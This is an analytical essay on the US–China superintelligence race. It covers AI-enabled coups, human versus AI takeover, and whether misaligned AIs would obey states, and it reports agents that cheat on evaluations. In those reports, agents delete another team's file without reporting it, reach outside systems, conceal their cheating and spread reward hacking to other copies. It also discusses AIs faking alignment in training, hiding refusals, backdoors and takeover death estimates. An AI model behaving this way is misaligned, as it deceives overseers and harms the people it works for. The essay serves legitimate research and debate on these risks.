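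If he is right about the value of a lead, the winner's identity affects the chance of misalignment as well as what happens if alignment succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that America would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and *q* the chance that China would. As before, *A*, *C* and *D* are the values of American control, Chinese control and no control. The advantage of America building it is then:

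(1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) + (*q* − *p*)(*C* − *D*)

The second term is zero when the two risks are equal, which gives the earlier formula. If the risks differ, even someone indifferent between American and Chinese rule should care who wins. Suppose America, with a long lead, would have a 10% chance of losing control, while China, in a hurry, would have a 30% chance. The risk of disaster would then be 20 percentage points higher if China won than if America did.

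But this argument depends on the size of the lead rather than the kind of government, since China could also slow down if it were two years ahead.

How a country gets its lead also matters. A laboratory that skips safety tests to get six months ahead has already given up some of the care that the extra time was supposed to allow. In a 2026 essay, Amodei recommends holding China back instead, by refusing to sell it chips and the equipment to make them. He thinks this could slow autocracies for a few years and give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. He doesn't think anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop altogether.

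Theft could erase such a lead overnight. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key methods, some of which a person could explain in a one-hour call. If China stole a finished AI system that could do AI research, it could start its own period of rapid AI improvement, and might overtake America by being less cautious.

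Many opponents of AI regulation argue that safety rules would themselves lose America the race. Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. His estimate runs as follows:

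1. Two nonprofits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million.
2. Training OpenAI's next major model would probably cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add around a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the cost closer to 1%.
4. The next round of rules, perhaps including outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1%.
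5. America had about ten times as much computing power as China. With training 2% more expensive, it could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of ten times.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, the rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days. Exporting chips to China would shorten it far more. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued. Large-scale sales to China could reduce America's advantage to about twofold.

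Alexander makes a good case that these laws would not lose America the race. One reason is that they require little beyond disclosure and testing. Aschenbrenner's safety measures would slow America much more. If America gave half its computing power to alignment, a tenfold advantage would shrink to fivefold, which by Alexander's conversion is a loss of about four to seven months. The actual lead in models has also been shorter than Alexander's one to two years. A six-month delay would use up nearly all of the average seven-month gap, and when the gap was only four months, it would have put China ahead. A pause long enough that it might help with alignment could therefore use up America's whole lead.

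The US government would also have to want to use its lead this way, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They note that the Trump administration cites the danger of falling behind competitors as a reason not to regulate AI. A government that reasons like this might use a lead only to get further ahead.

China might also attack before America reaches superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires America to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then either to intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or to disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. They see some reasons why China might hold back. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, doubt that cyberattacks would stop it, or decide that bombing a nuclear power's data centres was too dangerous. An attack would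 become more likely if Chinese leaders could see that American AI was improving extremely fast.

Aschenbrenner sees this danger. He expects huge incentives to strike first, and his proposed deal is meant to give China a better option than a last-ditch attack. But he would offer it just as America was about to become unbeatable. China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon break it without fear of punishment. Amodei's hope of ending autocracy would make that promise even harder to believe.

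*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Aschenbrenner himself could provoke a race by describing AI as a matter of national security. Some evidence suggests that China was not racing in 2025. Alexander described its strategy as "fast follow", staying a year or two behind in models while getting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner. He inferred that most Chinese decision-makers didn't believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would consider a two-year delay disastrous. Aschenbrenner predicted that they would change their minds as AI became more impressive, whatever Americans said about it. If he is right, quieter American rhetoric would delay a race only briefly.

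Rendall and colleagues also raise the danger that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Amodei shares this concern. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors who might use AI to seize power, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of smaller autocracies and AI companies. Democracies have laws and customs that stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on the public, but a government could use AI tools to get around these safeguards because so few people are needed to operate them. He notes that some of the safeguards are already eroding. He is most worried that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

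He thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In his later essay, he would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk. A president who already commanded an obedient drone army could ignore all of these laws, so Congress would have to pass them and have them built into the weapons before anyone has such an army.

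## Views that fear any human controller, or see little difference between them

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a democracy to control superintelligence because they expect human control to be worth having. Other writers doubt this. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, suspects that a person who took over the world with AI might be worse than an AI that took over for itself. The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks that no government, democratic or not, could safely hold an obedient superintelligence for long. Some people think that a future under the Chinese Communist Party would be tolerable, or hardly worse than one under the United States.

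### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson makes his argument in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note. He first compares AIs with the average human. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from bad behaviour when nobody catches them. Developers mostly reward AIs for being helpful, honest and kind, and they can monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson finds today's models nicer and more honest than most humans, and he expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

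Davidson compares the kind of human who would seize power with the kind of AI that would, because neither a randomly chosen human nor a typical AI would take over the world. This comparison makes the AI look worse, since a takeover suggests that its alignment failed. The range of possible values also matters, because most people want familiar things such as friendship, pleasure and games, whereas an AI might want almost anything.

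Even if AIs have better values than humans on average, the AIs that seize power can be worse than the humans who do. As an invented example, suppose human values follow a bell curve with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and higher scores are better. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who do so will average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8.

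Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because bad goals are not the main reason for seizing power. Someone with admirable goals might also seize power to achieve them. Respect for law and other people's freedom is usually what stops people. The nearest equivalent in an AI is *corrigibility*, a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they had given it bad values. For example, an AI that wanted to cure diseases might take over because governments were getting in its way.

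Davidson also expects the people most willing to seize power to have "dark triad" traits: narcissism, ruthless manipulation and psychopathy. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely of an AI, even one with very strange goals. He allows that such people often do harm to get ahead and might behave better once they had everything. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

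He also identifies a serious weakness in his own case. Developers increasingly train AIs on automated tasks, such as writing software, and reward them for success rather than kindness. An AI shaped mainly by this training might care about finishing tasks and using resources efficiently. If it took over, it could spend much of the future on things of no value to anyone.

One reader on the forum LessWrong said the arguments in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* had persuaded him of the opposite, that a human takeover would be better in expectation, though he was very uncertain. Others attacked the starting assumption that AIs are nice. They argued that a capable AI that wanted power would behave well during training whatever its goals, so its good behaviour would reveal little about them. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson would be right if alignment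 was easy but wrong if it was hard.

This objection is more damaging than the one about variance. If developers can't tell a kind AI from one that is pretending to be kind, Davidson has no good reason to expect the average AI to have better values than the average human.

Another commenter replied that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead and most of what people want, whether love or cowering obedience, requires other people. A critic answered that nobody knows what a human with absolute power would do, because nobody has ever had it. The critic argued that even Hitler needed others to cooperate, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he liked better. The commenter replied that the survivors would at least have a chance of living in a better world one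 day.

Davidson mostly compares how well each kind of ruler would use the resources of the whole future. The case for preferring an AI takeover is considerably weaker for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because they would give more weight to the risk of extinction.

### Why obedient AI might be dangerous in anyone's hands

Friederich's argument, published in 2023, does not require an unusually wicked ruler. It goes roughly like this:

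1. An intent-aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want.
2. Because it is far more capable than any human, it gives them more power than any existing technology, including nuclear weapons.
3. They could use that power for conquest or for a permanent dictatorship. They might also hand so much authority to the AI that they lost control of it after all.
4. Even if the first operators are benevolent, power may change them, and other people will eventually replace them.
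5. So somebody will almost certainly abuse the power catastrophically in time.

Friederich uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. Misalignment is mainly a transition risk, which nearly disappears once people learn how to align AGI. Abuse of aligned AGI is a state risk, which lasts as long as the technology does. If the chance of catastrophic abuse were 1% a year, it would be about 63% over a century and almost 100% over a thousand years.

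That calculation assumes the annual risk never falls. Seth Herd argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that it probably would fall, because secure power "purifies". He thinks past rulers did terrible things mainly because they were greedy, misinformed or afraid of being overthrown. A ruler with a loyal artificial superintelligence (ASI), he says, would have unlimited wealth, honest advice and no rivals, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome from one person's rule at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%.

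These estimates rest on little evidence. Herd says that history offers only tangential evidence, since no ruler has ever been completely secure, and his account of Russian serfdom, his main historical example, comes entirely from two AI models. One critic of *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* summed up the argument as "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The critic added that a person who would hurt others for a small profit is already bad, even if there is no longer any profit to be made. Herd replied that most people, including most powerful people, have more empathy than sadism. That may be true, but a ruler could also want worship or obedience, which wealth alone doesn't provide. Herd would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence until people understand the problem better. He favours concentrated power only when the alternative is giving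 many people AIs that could each invent new weapons.

Democracies could respond to Friederich's concern by letting only elected leaders use the most powerful AI and limiting what they can do with it. He thinks this would fail because an AI aligned with a leader would help that leader break the rules, like an army that put the president's wishes above the constitution. The people who had to enforce the limits would be much weaker than the leader.

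Amodei's proposal to let judges switch off autonomous weapons partly avoids this problem, but only if the weapons would obey a judge over the president. Friederich goes further and proposes that democracies build AGI that no individual could command. He calls this arrangement an "intergenerational social project" and compares the AGI to a university or a constitutional court, which serve the public partly by resisting powerful people.

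An AI built to resist a tyrant could also resist people trying to fix its mistakes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, presents this as a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity, while an aligned one would give some humans so much power that, plausibly, no human could be trusted with it. Work that makes AI more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but make misuse more dangerous.

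*By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* makes a similar argument about a superintelligence built in America. Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds one and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The AI could defeat the army if the president sent it to capture the data centres, and DARPA could refuse if Congress ordered it to hand over the system. Democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to.

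The essay considers two ways to avoid this outcome. Many people might have powerful AI, with progress slow enough that nobody gets far ahead, or the AI might refuse orders that violate civil liberties. A commenter objected that the argument assumes one person could gain uncontested control before anyone responded, and expected a messier struggle in which more of democracy survived. The same disagreement about speed divides people over decisive strategic advantage.

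### Coups with AI

A coup usually needs many conspirators, but Davidson and his colleagues argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove that need. They focus on seizures of power within one country but think similar dynamics could let someone take over the world. Davidson considers the danger about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected. He has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at roughly 10%, compared with perhaps a 2% chance of a coup if there were no AI.

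People outside government could also plot to take power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their most advanced systems internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without outside oversight, they could start using it to gather power long before the public knew the model existed. The study also describes how power could shift by accident if a government came to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations.

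*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI strengthens the state but makes its ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that supply them, much as rulers have always depended on armies they also feared. Officials might keep signing orders while AI systems determined which orders were possible. Governments have traditionally guarded against coups by dividing armed force among rival organisations. Dividing control of AI would offer similar protection only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovery.

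Dictators also risk losing power to the people who run their AI systems. A Chinese leader who automated the security services would have less to fear from ordinary officers but more from whoever maintained the system. "Chinese control" could therefore mean control by a faction, a security chief or a few engineers.

Amodei's point that human soldiers and police limit a government's brutality applies to democracies too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that soldiers and police give some protection to the part of the population they come from, because they may overthrow a government that harms that group too much, or stand aside while others do.

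Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic. They argue that people who worry about lock-in underestimate the institutional forces that have kept liberal societies going despite earlier predictions of crisis. They examine the standard arguments for markets and democracy and, according to Forethought's interview about the paper, also titled *Liberalism Forever*, claim that most still hold after transformative AI and that several become stronger. The past success of liberal societies is evidence for their view, but it comes from a time when every government needed the cooperation of many people. Even if democracy would still be the best system, people might be unable to defend it against someone with an obedient superintelligence.

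A human coup might also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily have other people monitor it. If the AI was secretly misaligned, they would give it an excellent opportunity to take power itself.

### A future run by the Chinese Communist Party

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) asks what life would be like if China gained a decisive advantage and its AI obeyed the Party. OscarD, who works on international AI governance and is not American, wanted to check whether preferring the United States came only from having American friends. The essay takes a fairly utilitarian approach, counting how well people's lives go and giving no separate weight to democracy, diversity or rights. OscarD acknowledges that giving these separate weight would make Chinese rule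 look considerably worse.

By this standard, some common objections to the Party are much weaker. The Party persecutes Uyghurs and Tibetans, but OscarD expects almost everyone in a Party-run future to be culturally Han Chinese, so the treatment of minorities today would be a tiny part of a history involving trillions of people. This reassurance is grim, since minorities might be so few partly because the Party had assimilated them by force.

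OscarD also thinks repression might ease. A government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear protests or dissident speech. If tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who turned violent, the police would have less need to control what people thought. A superintelligence could also make central planning more efficient and prevent blunders like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial and agricultural campaign. OscarD tentatively concludes that average welfare might be fairly high.

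The essay itself gives reasons to doubt the prediction about repression. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly established, and free speech may not be worth much if it cannot change anything. The prediction also depends on the Party repressing people mainly out of fear. A commenter on another essay suggested that the Party might use AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than human officials can. If the Party wants conformity for its own sake, being secure would only make it easier to impose.

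OscarD thinks most of the future's potential value would be lost even if people lived well. The best possible future may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. Past moral progress widened concern to include peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD believes most of it began in the West. A pluralistic society seems more likely to continue that progress than one where a few Party leaders hold all the power. This could matter enormously if future civilisation includes vast numbers of animals or conscious digital minds. OscarD blames the system of government rather than Chinese culture, noting that Taiwan shares much of that culture but is far more liberal and pluralistic.

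OscarD therefore still prefers an American lead, partly because a Chinese lead would probably mean less work on preventing misalignment. The essay supports limiting China's access to computing power, but also welcomes more Chinese thinking about AI safety and moral progress. In the comments, OscarD was fairly confident in preferring an American lead but unsure how much better the resulting future would be.

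Several commenters thought the comparison was too kind to America. Wei Dai said that the West also has more believers in eternal divine punishment, and that Western government might not survive AGI anyway. He was torn, and thought he might slightly prefer a future dominated by the Party, despite his family's history with it. David Althaus replied with a survey in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment. The researchers excluded nearly two-thirds of the original 2,980 participants, many for failing attention checks or admitting that they had not answered honestly, so the survey is weak evidence about either country's future rulers.

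Another commenter complained that the essay treats the Party's current values as permanent, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century. OscarD answered that a superintelligence could end such changes. Someone else asked whether America would remain a liberal democracy once it had AGI. OscarD agreed there was a real danger that it would not, but thought a risk of losing democracy was better than not having it in the first place.

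Joseph Chu argued that the Party, still nominally communist, might share the wealth from AI more equally than American companies would. OscarD worried that a state would neglect people without political power once it no longer needed their labour. A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* added that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism", while American voters get regular chances to change course. Those chances would help only if elections still mattered after the government had a superintelligence.

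A June 2026 essay, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, sees even less difference between the two countries. Its author, a citizen of an American ally, says the White House already uses AI for illegal wars and hacking, and has shown itself open to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The author also doubts that America would share the benefits of superintelligence fairly, given how unequally it shares its wealth now. The essay concludes that a Chinese victory "wouldn't be much worse", although the author would still choose American control as the better of two bad options.

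Much of this evidence concerns how the two governments behave while they still face courts, voters, rivals or the possibility of revolt. It is a weaker guide to what they would do without those limits. How each has used force abroad is also relevant to that question.

### What these views imply for the ranking of outcomes

People with these views would put different numbers into the earlier formula for the advantage of America building a superintelligence, (1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) + (*q* − *p*)(*C* − *D*). Here *A*, *C* and *D* are the values of American control, Chinese control and no control, and *p* and *q* are the risks that America and China, respectively, would lose control of it.

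On Davidson's view, some forms of human control are worse than *D*, but *A* and *C* need not both be, because a government that follows its own laws is very different from a dictator who has seized the world. If Chinese control amounted to that kind of dictatorship, *C* could be lower than *D*. A greater chance that China would lose control of its AI would then count in favour of China building it, the reverse of the usual argument.

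On Friederich's view, both *A* and *C* have very low value in the long run, even if American control would be better at first. He would rank a world without AGI above either of them. His preferred future is hard to place in this ranking, because nobody would command the AI and yet people would live well. The outcome in which nobody controls a superintelligence therefore includes both the future he hopes for and the one Yudkowsky fears, and it makes little sense to give them the same value.

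OscarD ranks *A* above *C*, with a modest gap in ordinary welfare and a potentially enormous one in what civilisation could eventually become. The size of the overall gap depends on how much someone cares about the distant future. For people who think Chinese control would be nearly as good as American control, *A* − *C* is close to zero, so the comparison depends almost entirely on (*q* − *p*)(*C* − *D*). If they also think human control by either country is better than none, they should favour whichever country is less likely to lose control.

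## Whether a state could use a superintelligence that does not share its aims

The formula for the advantage of America building a superintelligence gives an uncontrolled system the same value, *D*, whichever country built it. This would be right if a misaligned superintelligence were useless to its builders from the start. But it might work for them for a time, as many people work hard for employers whose aims they don't share. If a government that had built one ordered it to kill a great many people, would the order make any difference?

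### Four possible responses

| What the AI does | Why | Would the government save lives by not giving the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Obedience still serves its own goals | Yes, for as long as the AI would have obeyed |
| Offers a bargain | It needs a state's help to gain power | Yes, unless the AI finds another partner |
| Refuses | Killing conflicts with its goals or plans | No, because the AI would not have killed anyone |
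| Acts alone | It no longer needs any state | No, because people die anyway |

An AI that does not share a state's aims might still obey it because its builders have some power over it. For example, a Chinese system might want as much computing power as it can get, while its engineers can retrain it or switch it off, and give more data centres to systems that perform well. If it did not care whether people died, it would have good reason to design and release a deadly virus when told to, but little reason to do so unasked. The leadership could then prevent those deaths by not giving the order.

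How long a misaligned superintelligence would obey a state depends on the AI's goals. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. An AI with closed-ended goals might serve a state indefinitely, because it would have less to gain from seizing power. One with open-ended goals would probably stop obeying once it could defeat the state, and it would have no reason to give warning. Years of obedience would therefore be weak evidence that the AI would continue to obey.

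They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. An AI is statically aligned with its controller if their goals agree now, and dynamically aligned if their goals will still agree after the controller's goals change. Long, complicated plans need dynamic alignment, since an AI whose goals diverged from its controller's partway through might stop carrying them out. But with a very powerful AI, a single act of misuse could be catastrophic. Mass killing might therefore require less loyalty than the permanent dictatorship Aschenbrenner describes, which would need robot police to obey for decades. An AI releasing a virus would have to obey only until it had done so.

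An AI that lacked factories, soldiers or legal authority might approach a government with an offer. It could give a defence ministry a plan to destroy a rival state's missiles, and the plan could require putting the AI in charge of drone production. The ministry and the AI would both gain power, and many of the rival's people might die. The government could prevent these deaths by refusing, provided the AI could not take the plan to another state, a company or a faction in the army.

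A government that accepted would also have to worry about what would happen once the AI no longer needed it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies "for some transitional period". Bales makes the related point that whether AI systems would join forces to seize power depends partly on whether humans have anything to offer an alliance.

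An AI might also refuse to carry out a mass killing, either because its developers had trained it to refuse or because it calculated that the killing would put its own plans at risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an AGI that consistently aimed to resist misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. The result would then be the same whether or not the government wanted to kill. The AI might also hide its refusal, for example by handing over a virus that it knew would not spread.

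A superintelligence's refusal to obey a government would only partly protect people. Someone might have planted a backdoor during training, a hidden trigger unknown to the AI that would make it obey. The government could also have its engineers retrain the system until it complied. Even if the AI kept refusing, the government could still kill people with the weapons it already had, so the government's own restraint would still matter.

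Finally, the AI might act alone and kill people to achieve its own goals. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy into a hierarchy with one state on top, but that a system that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". The Chinese leadership would then be in as much danger as everyone else, and its willingness to spare people would not protect them.

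One system could do several of these things in turn, such as obeying for two years and then seizing power. Restraint during those two years would give the people spared two more years of life, plus whatever chance they had of surviving the takeover. The value of restraint therefore depends partly on how deadly a takeover would be.

### How many people an AI takeover would kill

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Greenblatt finds it implausible that this is overwhelmingly likely. In the notes for Redwood Research, he estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now alive would die, averaged over the possibilities, and that there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. (He counts people as dead if AIs change them, without their consent, in ways they would consider as bad as death.)

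Greenblatt sees three reasons why people might die. Killing might make it easier for AIs to take power or keep it. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. AIs might also kill people as a side effect of industry, by boiling the oceans or taking the biosphere apart for materials. Finally, an AI might simply want people dead, although Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

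Greenblatt thinks that industrial expansion by AIs would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. But sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. They might spare people if they cared about humans even slightly, or if somebody else rewarded them for it. Greenblatt's candidates for that role include aliens whom the AIs might meet later and parties with whom they could never communicate. Dealing with the latter would rely on what philosophers call acausal trade, in which each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do.

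His calculation goes roughly like this:

1. There is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or were competing with each other. This leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient.
3. The AIs might care about people a good deal more than slightly, or might not want rapid industrial growth. Allowing for this, there is about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.
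4. A wish to kill people contributes perhaps an 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction.
5. If industry does not cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.
6. Together, these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die. That adds roughly another 25 percentage points, so about half of humanity dies on average.

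Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to kill more people during a takeover. A system far stronger than every army might take over with hardly any deaths, while one that people could still resist might have to kill most of them to be confident of winning. Failed attempts could kill many people too.

These figures are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". One reader replied that they couldn't put the chance that AIs would care even a little any higher than 10–15%, arguing that getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake would require alignment to go very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. If 15% replaces 85% in the first step, the chance that a slight motive would save people from industry falls from about 70% to 12%. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* was closer to Greenblatt, and thought that billions of deaths were "more like a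 50% than a 99% chance".

Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what people do, and notes that any survivors would be disempowered. But the numbers matter to someone comparing an AI takeover with life under a foreign government, because a one-in-four chance of extinction is much less bad than a near certainty.

They also affect how much it matters who builds a misaligned system. Let *D* now be the value of a world in which America builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, and *E* the value of one in which China does. If both countries have the same risk *p* of losing control, the advantage of America building it is:

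(1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) + *p*(*D* − *E*)

The second term is zero if neither government could use a misaligned system. But suppose that *p* is 99.5% and that one misaligned system in ten would obey an order to kill before it broke free. Suppose also that one government would order the deaths of 100 million people and the other would not. Lasting control then accounts for 500,000 expected deaths, and temporary obedience for almost ten million. If half of those ten million would have died in the later takeover anyway, temporary obedience still adds about five million deaths, ten times as many as lasting control.

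The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true figure could be far lower. But even someone who is nearly certain that the system would be misaligned has reason to care who builds it, unless they are also nearly certain that it would never obey an order to kill.

### Why obedience training can make misuse easier

Alignment research could change which of the four responses is most likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* examines how far current techniques reduce the risk of a takeover while making misuse easier.

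The basic argument is that people cannot plan to cause a catastrophe with a system whose behaviour they can neither predict nor direct. A dictator needs AI to be predictable and useful, just as a hospital does, and alignment techniques make it so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look mainly at two kinds of technique. One is learning from feedback, in which people or another AI rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give highly rated answers. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty would also make a model better at giving accurate instructions for building a weapon. Training for harmlessness should counteract this, but developers can undo it with a small amount of further training.

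The other technique, representation engineering, is to find the patterns inside a model that correspond to a trait, such as honesty or a tendency to seek power, and then strengthen or weaken them. Engineers can also use it to make a model less honest or more likely to seek power.

Ordinary users often need cleverly worded requests to get round a model's safeguards, but developers can change the model itself, and a government that controls the developers can make them do it. If a Chinese company had trained its AI to refuse to kill, a state laboratory could use the same methods to remove the refusal. Corrigibility creates a similar problem, because people who can correct an AI can also repurpose it.

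Some safety work may avoid the tradeoff. Closed-ended goals might make an AI less inclined to seize power but no more useful to a tyrant. Developers could also align an AI with everyone's interests rather than one group's, though someone could overwrite its goals later. Robustness research tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or deliberately misleading inputs. This research could make an AI harder to trick without making it more obedient, but if the AI's goals were already bad, it might also make those goals harder to change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about governance, such as slowing races and requiring outside risk assessments, which could reduce both dangers.

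Partial alignment might combine the two dangers, because an AI could be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order but not to stay under control afterwards.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative because they examine only a few techniques and developers may soon use others. The conclusion is more convincing when applied to developers than to users, and a state that runs its own laboratories is in the same position as a developer.

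The tradeoff complicates the suggestion by Rendall and colleagues that a state that learned to align a superintelligence would have reason to share the method with its rival. If America gave the method to China, a Chinese system would be less likely to escape but more likely to carry out an order to attack America. Permissive action links were easier to share because they hindered unauthorised launches without making Soviet missiles better at hitting American cities. America would have reason to share an alignment method only if it feared an escaped Chinese superintelligence more than an obedient one.

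### How far current models obey

Nobody can run these tests on a superintelligence, but today's models already do most of what people ask while sometimes cheating.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

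OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. It also lists open models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

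The UK's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in July 2026. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of characters in simulated computer systems while following set rules. The Chinese-language account *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five models tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 most often (67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview least often (7.8%).

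In one run, a setup error made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alarm. Models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and their written reasoning did not always reveal it. The institute cautions that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

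A state would probably run many copies of its AI, and disobedience can spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anything from their teammates. Of the agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of those that had not. Catching one disobedient copy might therefore not solve a government's problem.

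Companies release models that cheat in several percent of tests, so they evidently don't wait for perfect obedience, and a government that feared losing a race might not wait either. But these tests measure shortcuts on set tasks, which are weak evidence about whether a model has lasting goals of its own and cannot show what it would do if it could overpower its developers. Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model may have recognised the test, and a superintelligence that was obeying only until it could break free would have a strong reason not to cheat.

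## Whether an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage would kill at scale

If an authoritarian state built a superintelligence, kept control of it and gained a decisive strategic advantage, its leaders could kill almost anyone they chose. No government has ever had that much power, so the closest evidence comes from when weaker governments have killed large numbers of people and when they have held back.

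### What predicts mass killing

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel thought unchecked power was the main cause of mass killing by governments. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2010) cites his estimate that governments killed almost 170 million civilians between 1900 and 1987, as well as a count of 12 to 25 million deaths in about 50 mass killings since the Second World War. Rummel's total is larger partly because it covers both world wars and includes deaths that governments caused through reckless indifference, as in Soviet labour camps.

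Rummel found that totalitarian governments killed far more of their own people than democracies did, even after he allowed for wealth, culture and ethnic diversity. But a government's level of democracy did not predict how many foreigners it killed. So even if he was right, his research is better evidence of danger to people in China than to people elsewhere.

Later research gives regime type a smaller role in mass killing. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings*, found that from 1820 to 1998 massacres were less likely in very democratic countries, but the risk did not fall steadily as countries became more democratic. Esteban and colleagues used yearly data on countries from 1960 to 2007. In a simple comparison, democracies were much less likely to be committing mass killings. The difference shrank or disappeared once the researchers controlled for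 killings already under way the year before and for other differences between countries, such as how much they traded.

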